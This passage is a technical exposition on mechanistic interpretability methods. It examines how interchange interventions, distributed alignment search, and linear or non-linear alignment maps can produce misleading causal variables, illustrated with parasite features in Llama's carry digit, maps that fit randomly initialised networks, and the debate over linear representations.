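The MLP direction in GPT-2 clearly fails this check: swapping it causes a drop of 46.7%, compared with −8% for swapping the whole layer. Swapping the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), even though the other evidence suggests that GPT-2 uses this direction. A ratio above 1 therefore shows that the effect is too large, but doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

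A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the direction is right, either. If the experimenter treats all three hidden neurons of the toy network as one state, swapping the whole state and swapping along the misleading direction both give an output of 3. The check detects the problem only if the experimenter swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$ without $h_3$, so it still depends on a sensible choice of components. It also can't show whether a direction leaves other variables unchanged, which requires a separate test such as RAVEL's isolation score.

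## The carry digit in addition: unrelated directions joined into one variable

The misleading swap in the toy network worked by activating a neuron that is 0 on every input. A swap can also mislead when both directions it joins vary in ordinary runs, if the two are unrelated. This probably happened when researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for the carry digit in two-digit addition.

### The carry as a high-level variable

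Someone who adds 27 and 64 on paper adds 7 and 4 first, writes down a 1 and carries a 1 to the tens column. Mueller and colleagues proposed this procedure as a hypothesis about how language models add, and made it one of the tasks in their benchmark. Let $O$ be the sum of the ones digits, $T$ the sum of the tens digits and $C$ the carry. The rules are

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } O > 9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{answer} = 10\,(T + C) + (O \bmod 10).$$

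For 27 + 64, $O = 11$, $T = 8$ and $C = 1$, so the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, $O = 9$, so there is no carry and the answer is 29. Copying the carry from the second problem into the first leaves $O$ and $T$ unchanged but sets $C$ to 0, which gives $10 \times 8 + 1 = 81$. A swap that copied the second problem's whole answer would give 29 instead, and so would fail this test.

Changing the carry changes the answer by 10. With random ones digits, 45% of problems have a carry, so two random problems have the same carry about half the time. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 50% on random pairs.

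Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these problems right, yet DAS with rotations doesn't find a carry variable in it. A search in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has public checkpoints from earlier stages of its training, also failed (Dalton, 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*). Linear probes could decode the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then ran Boundless DAS and tested it on 64 pairs of problems in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Swapping the subspace it found gave the predicted answer for one pair in an early version of the model and eight pairs in the final version. Replacing the complete activations of eight consecutive tokens in one layer never gave the predicted answer.

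Dalton doesn't conclude that the model has no carry. The search may have been in the wrong place, the training may have failed, or "the carry" may be the wrong description of what the model computes. The successful probes don't settle whether the model has a carry either. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) acknowledges this limit for its own probes of Llama 3 8B.

### Making gender control the verb

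A slightly more flexible search does seem to find the carry in Llama, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that it finds something else. To introduce the problem, they use a variable that no competent language model should have.

In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. Sutter and colleagues made up an algorithm that uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. It continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A model that knows English doesn't follow this rule, so no part of it should behave like the rule's gender variable.

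But we can easily build a model in which a part does. We start with a model that handles number correctly and has a direction that controls the number of the next verb. We then add one neuron that holds −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. This neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't change the model's answers.

To see how a swap can link the two, let $g$ be the value of the gender neuron and $n$ the position along the verb direction. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model answers "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" if it is negative, and that every singular subject gives $n = -2$. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, an experimenter has these options:

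| What the experimenter copies | $g,\ n$ afterwards | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1, −2 | is |
| $g$, keeping $n$ fixed | 1, −2 | is |
| Both $g$ and $n$ | 1, −2 | is |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ | 0, −1 | is |
| $g$, keeping $n - 2g$ fixed | 1, 2 | are |

The last row describes the two numbers with new coordinates, $g$ and $n - 2g$, without losing any information. The experimenter copies $g$, the subject's gender. But if $g$ rises by 2 while $n - 2g$ stays the same, $n$ must rise by 4, which is enough to change the verb.

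The fourth row shows the kind of swap that ordinary DAS uses. It moves the state in the right direction but not far enough. If singular subjects gave $n = -\tfrac12$ instead of −2, the swap would raise $n$ to $\tfrac12$ and make gender control the verb too.

Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs (here $g$) a discriminative direction, and the one that controls the output (here $n$) a steering direction. A parasite feature combines the two so that a difference along the first causes movement along the second, although the model doesn't connect them. The illusion in GPT-2's MLP is a special case, in which later layers don't use the discriminative direction at all. In general, the model may use both directions, but for different purposes.

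### When a linear map can join two directions

The main theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can always make such a link. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix, copies the first new coordinate from source to base, and converts the result back. The activations become

$$\tilde h = h(b) + \big(r \cdot (h(s) - h(b))\big)\, w,$$

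where $r$ is the first row of the matrix and $w$ is the first column of its inverse. The swap reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and moves the state along $w$. A rotation has $r = w$, so it must read and write along the same direction. Other linear maps only need $r \cdot w = 1$. In the last row of the table, $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2)$, so the swap reads only gender but mainly changes the verb.

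The theorem has three conditions:

1. The model has a steering direction. Moving a state past a threshold one way gives one output, and moving it past a threshold the other way gives the other output.
2. The model has a discriminative direction, along which the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of a gap.
3. The two directions aren't parallel, and the states within each class are close enough together along the discriminative direction.

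How close is close enough depends on the other distances. Let every state be at least $\delta$ from the middle of the gap, and let two states in the same class differ by at most $\sigma$ along the discriminative direction. Along the steering direction, let the thresholds be at $\pm\theta$, let no state be further than $M$ from zero, and let every state be at least $\gamma$ from a threshold. The requirement is

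$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma} > \frac{M + \theta}{2\delta}.$$

The proof constructs a map with a multiplier $m$, the distance the swap moves a state along the steering direction per unit of difference along the discriminative direction. Two states from different classes differ by at least $2\delta$, so if $2\delta m$ is more than $M + \theta$, the swap pushes the base past the correct threshold wherever it started. Two states from the same class differ by at most $\sigma$, so if $\sigma m$ is less than $\gamma$, the swap doesn't push the base across a threshold. The inequality guarantees that some value of $m$ meets both conditions.

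The gender example used $m = 2$. Suppose $g$ varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men. Swapping between two women then changes $n$ by at most 0.4, which leaves it negative. Swapping from a woman into a man raises $n$ by at least 3.6, which makes it positive.

None of the conditions requires the discriminative direction to influence the steering direction. If they hold, success with a linear map shows only that the model can distinguish the inputs and that something can change its output.

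The proof requires the model's ordinary answers to already agree with the algorithm, a condition the theorem doesn't state. If the base and the source are the same sentence about a woman, swapping changes nothing, and the model still answers "is" where the made-up algorithm predicts "are". This algorithm therefore can't be an exact abstraction of a model that knows English. In the experiments, Sutter and colleagues set a weaker requirement by training the map to leave the verb unchanged when both subjects had the same gender. The missing condition doesn't matter for the carry, since Llama nearly always adds correctly.

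Restricting the search to rotations makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't rule them out. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, which requires $\delta > M + \theta$ and limited variation within each class along both directions. The classes have to be further apart because a rotation can turn at most half of a difference along one direction into movement along a perpendicular one.

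### Tests on Pythia-1B and Llama 3.1 8B

Sutter and colleagues compared two kinds of map. The first, as in ordinary DAS, rotates the activations and then swaps one coordinate. The second, which they call "rotation+linear", stretches or squeezes the plane of the first two coordinates after the rotation, then swaps one of them. The stretching adds only three adjustable numbers to a rotation with millions, so it is a far smaller change than allowing any invertible linear map.

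They looked for the gender-to-verb variable in Pythia-1B, a small open language model, at the last token of the subject. They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. Their score is the natural logarithm of how many times a swap multiplies the odds of the intended verb form, so a score of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 times higher. Rotations had some effect on the verb, and rotation+linear had a considerably stronger effect.

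Results from two other models give more reason to worry about ordinary DAS. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was 2.8 with rotation+linear (a factor of 17) and 2.0 with a rotation (a factor of 8). In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were nearly equal, and the rotation reached 2.5, a factor of about 12. Rotations also did better in most of GPT-2 Medium's layers, sometimes by a wide margin. Rotation+linear includes every rotation as a special case, so its lower scores there must come from the training and not from any limit on the map. In at least one model, then, ordinary DAS can make gender influence the verb as strongly as the more flexible method does. (Even a large factor doesn't necessarily make "are" more likely than "is", since the odds may have favoured "is" by more than that.)

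The researchers looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. They trained each map on 34,400 pairs of problems that Llama solves correctly and tested it on 1,000 others. Using rotations, they found no variable that worked consistently. Rotation+linear worked well in several layers and best in layer 20, where swapping one coordinate changed the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts.

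### Is the carry variable false?

A researcher could reasonably take this result as a discovery, because Llama may encode the carry in a way that a single rotated coordinate can't capture. If so, a more flexible map would be the right tool.

The gender example doesn't answer this, because gender and verb number are unrelated in English, whereas a carry should affect the tens digit in any calculation that has one. *Parasite Features* defines a parasite as a combination of "causally independent" directions but doesn't define independence exactly. It offers two conditions that it considers sufficient in general. The first, that the two features are unrelated in the training data, clearly fails for the carry. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output. The case against the carry variable therefore depends on measurements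 of Llama itself.

The most informative measurement maps the plane that rotation+linear found in layer 20. For each of many points across this plane, Sutter and colleagues took a random problem from the test set, moved its state to that point, and recorded how much the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a central region where the answer didn't change. The answer rose by 10 towards one end of the other diagonal and fell by 10 towards the opposite end.

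Suppose, as a simplification, that problems without a carry are at $(-1, 1)$ and those with one are at $(1, -1)$, and that the answer rises by 10 near $(1, 1)$ and falls by 10 near $(-1, -1)$. Copying the first coordinate from a problem with a carry into one without gives $(1, 1)$, so the answer rises by 10, as predicted. Copying both coordinates gives $(1, -1)$, where problems with a carry normally are, so the answer doesn't change. If the plane held a carry that later layers used, copying all of it should have worked at least as well as copying part.

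The result was different for a genuine variable, subject-verb number agreement. Sutter and colleagues trained rotation+linear on pairs such as "The key next to the counter" and "The keys next to the counter". In layer 2 of Pythia-1B, it scored 4.3, a factor of about 74. States from sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and states from sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs, so moving a state from one cluster to the other changes the verb.

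The main contrast between the pictures is sound, because the map has stretched the plane, and stretching can't change which output region a cluster falls in. But stretching can make almost any two directions perpendicular, so the right angle between the two diagonals in the parasitic cases means little, although Sutter and colleagues give it some importance.

They also trained new maps, on the same problems and the same layer, to make a change of carry move the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. A carry in two-digit addition is worth 10, so all of these amounts are wrong, yet the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. A similar map made the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that replacing a food word with an entertainment word multiplied the odds of the answer the map was trained to give by about 37. A high score for a carry worth 10 is therefore hardly any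 evidence that Llama has a carry variable, since the search would probably have succeeded anyway. These results don't prove that the variable is false, because a true variable would also pass a test that almost everything passes.

Finally, the researchers removed the plane from layer 20 by setting the part of the activations that lies in it to zero.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
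|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane that rotation+linear found | 98.8% |
| A random plane (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Removing the plane affects about three problems in a thousand, slightly more than removing a random plane. If it held the only copy of the carry digit, removing it should affect many more, because nearly half of all two-digit problems need a carry.

However, language models can compensate for damage, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Llama stored the carry twice and later layers used the second copy only when the first was missing. Swapping the first copy would change the answer by 10, but deleting it would have no effect, even though Llama normally used it. The ablation can't rule this out, but the map of the plane is evidence against it, because moving a problem into the other cluster would change the answer in such a model.

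Together, the three tests are fairly strong evidence that Llama doesn't represent a carry in this plane. They are much weaker evidence that Llama has no carry at all. Sutter and colleagues note that it could exist in a non-linear form. It could also be in another layer.

### Addition variables with more support

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, and their evidence is less vulnerable to this problem. They gave the model ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, such as "what month is six months after August?" They conclude that Llama answers this question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so Llama could have moved six places around a circle of twelve instead.

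They used DAS with rotations to look for three variables at the last token: the starting point (August), the number to add (six) and the result. Most of the change happened in the MLP of layer 18. The table gives the best IIA on test pairs, in percent, for the two inputs just before this MLP and for the result just after it.

| Task | Starting point | Number to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
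| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

These scores alone don't rule out parasite features, because rotations can find them too and these searches could use up to 16 dimensions. The high scores for the result are also the easiest to get, since copying a finished answer is enough. In ordinary sums, DAS separated the two inputs poorly.

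DAS stopped finding the input variables at the point where it should stop, which counts in their favour. Immediately after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points. If DAS could link any input to any output, it probably wouldn't fail so badly one step later.

Swaps between tasks are a much harder test, because Feucht and colleagues had trained DAS on each task separately, never on swaps between a sum and a question about months. When they copied the combined subspace for the two tasks' results from "6+8=" into questions about months, Llama tended to answer "February". In general, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a swap. For all three cycles, swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

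In the other direction, copying activations from "six months after August" into a sum made Llama answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the swap produced different numbers for them, so the activations must still have contained the original sum. Llama gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. A link that only exploited a coincidence in one task's prompts would be unlikely to work this well in another.

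The weekday results are less convincing, because the predictions worked only after the researchers assumed that Llama represents Monday as 5. They chose this numbering after seeing the results, used a different one in another experiment, and admit that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

Their ablation also gave a very different result from the carry ablation. They found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose output falls largely within the subspace DAS had found for the result of a sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 94.6% to 24.1%. Setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86.4%, so general damage to the layer can't explain the first result. Compensation can hide a component's importance, but it can't create a drop like this. The ablation directly tests whether Llama needs what DAS found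 for the result, but it doesn't show that the subspaces for the inputs are correct.

Another experiment by Feucht and colleagues is less relevant to parasite features. They trained probes on ordinary sums and used the resulting directions to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked on average, but they had to make the changes ten times as strong as the original values, and the method had little effect on some prompts. More importantly, the experiment shows that these are steering directions, but a parasite feature also contains a real steering direction.

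### A sum without a carry

Feucht and colleagues didn't look for a carry, but their results suggest why the search in layer 20 might have found a false one. Llama seems to have computed the sum by the end of layer 18. If the timing is the same for the prompts Sutter and colleagues used, their swaps in layer 20 changed a finished answer, and adding 3 to it might well be as easy as adding 10.

The 28 neurons also suggest different high-level variables, because they fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, the two neurons with a cycle of 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two to zero, Llama gave more probability to the neighbouring numbers, which have the wrong parity. This is what one would expect if the pair represents whether the sum is odd, although swapping their activations between odd and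 even sums would test this more directly.

A network that represents numbers as positions on circles may not need a carry. On a circle with 100 positions, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 64 is at 230.4. Adding the angles gives 327.6 degrees, which is the position of 91, without any check of whether 7 + 4 is more than 9. Llama's neurons may not add angles in exactly this way, but if their method is similar, the carry is easy to decode because it depends on the two numbers, even though no group of neurons would represent it as a separate cause of the answer.

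*The Shape of Addition* (2026) considers both the usual yes/no carry and a continuous "carry potential", which measures how much value has accumulated from the digits. If a model uses a continuous quantity like this, a yes/no variable would merge states with different effects, as total cholesterol does.

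## Randomly initialised networks: maps that fit any algorithm

In the search for the carry digit, adding only three adjustable numbers to a rotation probably produced a false variable. The theory of causal abstraction allows far more flexibility. Before dividing a layer into groups, a researcher may re-describe it with any invertible function, called an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on this map, nearly any network matches any algorithm that solves its task. They also trained flexible maps on untrained networks with random weights, and some of these maps scored 100%.

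### The theorem's five assumptions

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images of a fixed size.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
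4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each high-level variable can have its own coordinate, the layers come in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five hold, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%, meaning that the network agrees with the algorithm on every swap of values that real inputs produce, including swaps of several variables at once.

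Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The hand-built adding network doesn't satisfy it, because its hidden neurons hold only $x + y$ and $z$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same hidden activations, so no map could recover $x$ from those activations.

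### A map that contains the answers

We can illustrate the proof with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and whose hidden layer has different activations for each of the 1,000 inputs. We number the input (1, 3, 5) as 135, the input (4, 5, 6) as 456, and so on. The alignment map sends each hidden state to a vector whose coordinates all equal the input's number. With two coordinates, the states for these inputs become (135, 135) and (456, 456). The first coordinate alone identifies the input, so a state map can compute $x + y$ from it, or $y + z$, or any other function of the input.

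With 135 as the base and 456 as the source, copying the first coordinate gives (456, 135). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map can turn it back into any activations not already in use. The pair also identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what any algorithm predicts. An algorithm that adds $x$ and $y$ first predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so its map turns the pair back into activations that make the network output 14. An algorithm that adds $y$ and $z$ first predicts 1 + 11 = 12, so a different map turns the pair back into activations that make the same network output 12, and both maps score 100%.

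An invertible map must assign different activations to different pairs. This is possible because if one setting of the activations clearly gives the answer 14, so do all settings close enough to it. There are uncountably many of these settings and only countably many pairs, so each pair can have its own. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to keep track of values from earlier layers.

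The network contributes very little here, because the map contains the algorithm's answer for every pair and the network only has to be able to output it. The false link between gender and the verb worked similarly, but a linear map can only join one direction to another, whereas an unrestricted map can join any function of the input to any output.

The fifth assumption is necessary because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so the network's ordinary outputs must already be correct. The theorem therefore doesn't cover untrained networks, but they can still get a high IIA in practice because random test pairs almost never use the same input twice.

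### Equality networks before and after training

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map on the equality task, using networks with 16 neurons per layer. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search adds neurons to each group one at a time. The second kind is the rotation that DAS normally uses. The third is a reversible network, which splits the coordinates into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

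$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting $G(a')$ from $b'$ recovers $b$, and subtracting $F(b)$ from $a'$ then recovers $a$. The map is therefore invertible however complicated $F$ and $G$ are, and stacking several such layers makes it more flexible.

The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, IIA for the two equalities fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a map of ten reversible layers, IIA on held-out test pairs was nearly perfect in all three layers of the network. A swap with no effect would score about 50%.

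In a network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80% for the two equalities in the first layer. Simpler maps did worse before training and gradually improved as the network trained. A high score from the flexible map is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compare objects, considerably weaker than a high score from a simple map.

The flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm. In a trained network, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map for the algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the first object. The researchers searched 1.28 million random inputs for any two with the same activations, repeated the search ten times, and found none. The information was therefore still in the activations, and by the theorem's reasoning a perfect map should exist.

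The problem was learning it. When trained on only 1,000 pairs, the reversible network scored over 99% on those pairs. When trained on 1.28 million, it never scored above 55% on them. It could apparently memorise a small set of answers but not a large one, and it found no general rule.

Measurements of the activations suggest why. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two inputs that agreed on both equalities was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one. The ratio was about 45, up from about 2 in the raw inputs. Training had brought inputs with the same equalities close together, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. A reversible network of limited size can therefore still distinguish some algorithms from others, even though an unlimited map can't.

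### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

A second task is a better test because the researchers controlled which algorithm the network used. The network sees three pairs of objects and must decide whether the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. The "and–or–and" algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns True if either is true. The "and–or" algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then returns True if both are true.

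Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one for each algorithm, to hold that algorithm's intermediate values in fixed groups of neurons in the second layer. They then tested both algorithms on each network. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Neurons or rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| And–or–and | And–or–and | 1.00 | 1.00 |
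| And–or–and | And–or | 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| And–or | And–or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And–or | And–or–and | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The simpler maps identify the right algorithm in both networks, but when the map is a reversible network, the two algorithms score almost the same. This is more worrying than the results on random weights, because a researcher could reject a high score on an untrained network as obviously wrong. Here the network and both algorithms solve the task, so a high score for the wrong algorithm would not look suspicious.

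### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models with public copies saved at many stages of training. They tested four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. The high-level variable was again the position of the repeated name. Each swap replaced half of the coordinates in the model's middle layer.

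Only the two larger of the four models learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as the alignment map, IIA was perfect for all four before training. After training, it was lower for the two smaller models, although the maps could still be fitted to them. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to reach.

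The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The result depended heavily on the map:

| Alignment map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Eight reversible layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Four reversible layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| One or two reversible layers | Perfect only later in training |
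| Rotation | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and approaches 100% only at the end |

Low scores from flexible maps can be misleading too. When the researchers trained a map for the smallest model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that there was no match. The researchers also repeated the main experiment on five copies of the largest model, each trained from a different random starting point. They found no good map for one copy, even though it had learned the task. They attributed this to poor training of the map, which they lacked the computing power to tune thoroughly.

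### New sentences, new names

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. It has a separate entry for every pair, so there is no reason to expect a map learned from some pairs to work on others. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. However, the maps in the experiments did work on data they weren't trained on, so they can't have been just lists of training pairs.

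For the language models, shared names explain part of this. The test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model on entirely different names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained version. For the trained version, IIA was still perfect with a reversible network and fairly high with a rotation. The maps for the untrained model had probably learned something about particular names, while the trained model represents the order of names in a way that doesn't depend on the specific names.

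On the equality task, a map scored over 80% on an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this result, because the test objects were new lists of random numbers. The map may instead have learned to compare the objects itself. Random weights scramble the input without losing much of it, and $F$ and $G$ are neural networks, so they could learn to work out from the scrambled version whether two objects are equal. That rule would work on new objects even though the network being studied never uses it. Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

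If this explanation is right, testing on new data can rule out a map that memorises but not one that does the computation itself. A stricter test would change something the map's own rule shouldn't be able to handle, as the new names apparently did, but it is hard to know in advance which changes would qualify.

### Accuracy and complexity

Researchers who used probes had already faced this problem. A probe that is too simple may miss information that the network has, while one that is too complex may memorise the labels or compute them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which the labels are random, so that a probe can score well only by memorising. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) measured how much a network's activations shorten the description of the labels. According to Sutter and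 colleagues, researchers never settled the debate.

The same remedies are available for alignment maps. A researcher could report IIA for a series of increasingly flexible maps. This would be informative for the largest Pythia model, because the map needed for a perfect score gets simpler as the model learns the task. But it doesn't always show which of two algorithms fits better. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one algorithm scores 85% with a rotation and 90% with two reversible layers, while another scores 80% and 100%. The first is better if simplicity matters most and the second if accuracy does, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy an extra layer is worth. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but maps flexible enough to find them may also find variables that aren't there.

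Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. This takes little compute compared with the original training, and any study that uses non-linear maps should probably include it. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the trained network's score is almost no evidence for the variable, though the variable might still be real.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy can mislead, though, because random weights preserve nearly everything about the input, while training may discard or compress what the task doesn't need. The smaller Pythia models scored lower after training than before, so a trained network could use a variable and still score no higher than its untrained copy. The control also doesn't help determine which of the two algorithms for the three-pair task a trained network uses.

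### How far are representations linear?

The usual response is to allow only linear maps. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions or flat subspaces of their activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are.

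Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have found linear representations of sentiment, of the latitude and longitude of places, and of many relations between words, and have changed models' behaviour by moving activations along some of the directions they found. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks consist largely of linear operations and so can easily manipulate features that lie along directions, which is a plausible reason to expect linear representations. But it calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers.

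The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks learned "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a symbol adds 1 along its own direction if it comes first, 0.1 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes third. A symbol that comes both first and third then adds a total of 1.01. Changing only the third symbol means changing only the last digit, and no linear map can put that digit on its own coordinate.

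Other well-known counterexamples are less of a problem for DAS. If a language model places the days of the week around a circle, no single direction represents the day, but the circle lies in a plane, and DAS can swap both coordinates in that plane. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore counts such features as linear but multi-dimensional, and reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. The improvement that non-linear maps brought for country and language in Llama 3.1 is not clear evidence of such a case, because the maps could have computed those attributes themselves.

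A representation can look non-linear because researchers are probing for the wrong variable. A small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello seemed to represent the board non-linearly, since linear probes could identify black and white pieces only 62–75% of the time. When researchers instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The two descriptions are equivalent if we know whose turn it is, but black pieces are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from those two variables.

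Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linearity is well defined only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. For example, researchers found that two language models had linear representations of relations whose terms often appear together, such as country and capital, but found none for relations whose terms appear together less often, such as company and chief executive. The main theoretical results also apply only to the last layer, just before the model chooses a word, so they don't support assuming linearity in the middle layers, where most searches for causal variables take place.

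Even if every feature is linear, an alignment map may not separate them all. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which means a linear method can read the features out. It proves that even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But an invertible map from 1,000 neurons produces only 1,000 coordinates, so at most 1,000 variables can each have their own group of coordinates at the same time.

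Researchers also have to decide which linear maps to allow. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Lengths and angles matter if representations are the same only up to rotation, but not if they are the same up to any invertible linear map. In *Parasite Features*, the probably false carry variable worked consistently only with a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, so requiring the map to be linear is too weak a restriction.

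Restricting the maps also makes the hypothesis itself hard to test, because a search limited to rotations can't find a non-linear encoding. The Pythia results incline Sutter and colleagues towards linearity, since IIA with rotations follows the model's accuracy, but they can't justify this formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

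### Which translations should count?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that if an object runs a program whenever its physical states can be mapped to the program's states, almost any object runs almost any program. Chalmers replied that the object must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the program. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem on unrestricted maps revives Putnam and Searle's argument in an even stronger form.

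In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a translation. The claim is always relative to a class of permitted translations, which might contain only rotations, all linear maps, or every invertible function.

They illustrate an unnatural translation with two circuits for the equality task. The first computes $B_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $B_2$ (whether the second pair matches), then outputs whether they are equal. The second computes $D_1$, which equals $B_1$, but it computes the final answer $D_2$ directly from all four objects and copies $D_2$ to the output. It has no variable for the second pair. $D_2$ is 1 exactly when $B_1 = B_2$, so we can recover $B_2$ by checking whether $D_1 = D_2$. This translation loses no information and turns the second circuit into the first.

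The two circuits differ when we intervene. In the first, setting $B_1$ to 0 doesn't change $B_2$. To get the same effect in the second, we must hold $D_1$ at 0 and replace the rule for $D_2$ so that it gives 1 exactly when the second pair doesn't match. The translation makes this look like setting one variable, although it involves rewriting part of the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to call the second circuit an implementation of the two-step algorithm, even with no limit on the translations. They argue that the translation gives real control, at least in principle, because every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to an operation on the system that has the predicted effect, and someone can change one variable without disturbing the others. Many people would still say that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about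 explanation, because a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

A good explanation, in their view, should help predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the two pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. If the child does this by working out whether each pair matches and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with a pair of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A translation made only to fit the original cases gives no reason to expect this, and no basis for predicting what a network will do after further training.

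This is a reasonable way to separate useful descriptions from useless ones, but accepting it means accepting most of what Sutter and colleagues claim. If implementation is that easy, we learn almost nothing from finding that a network implements an algorithm until we know which translation the researcher used. The control is also less impressive than it sounds, because with the map in the proof it amounts to looking up the desired answer and choosing activations that produce it.

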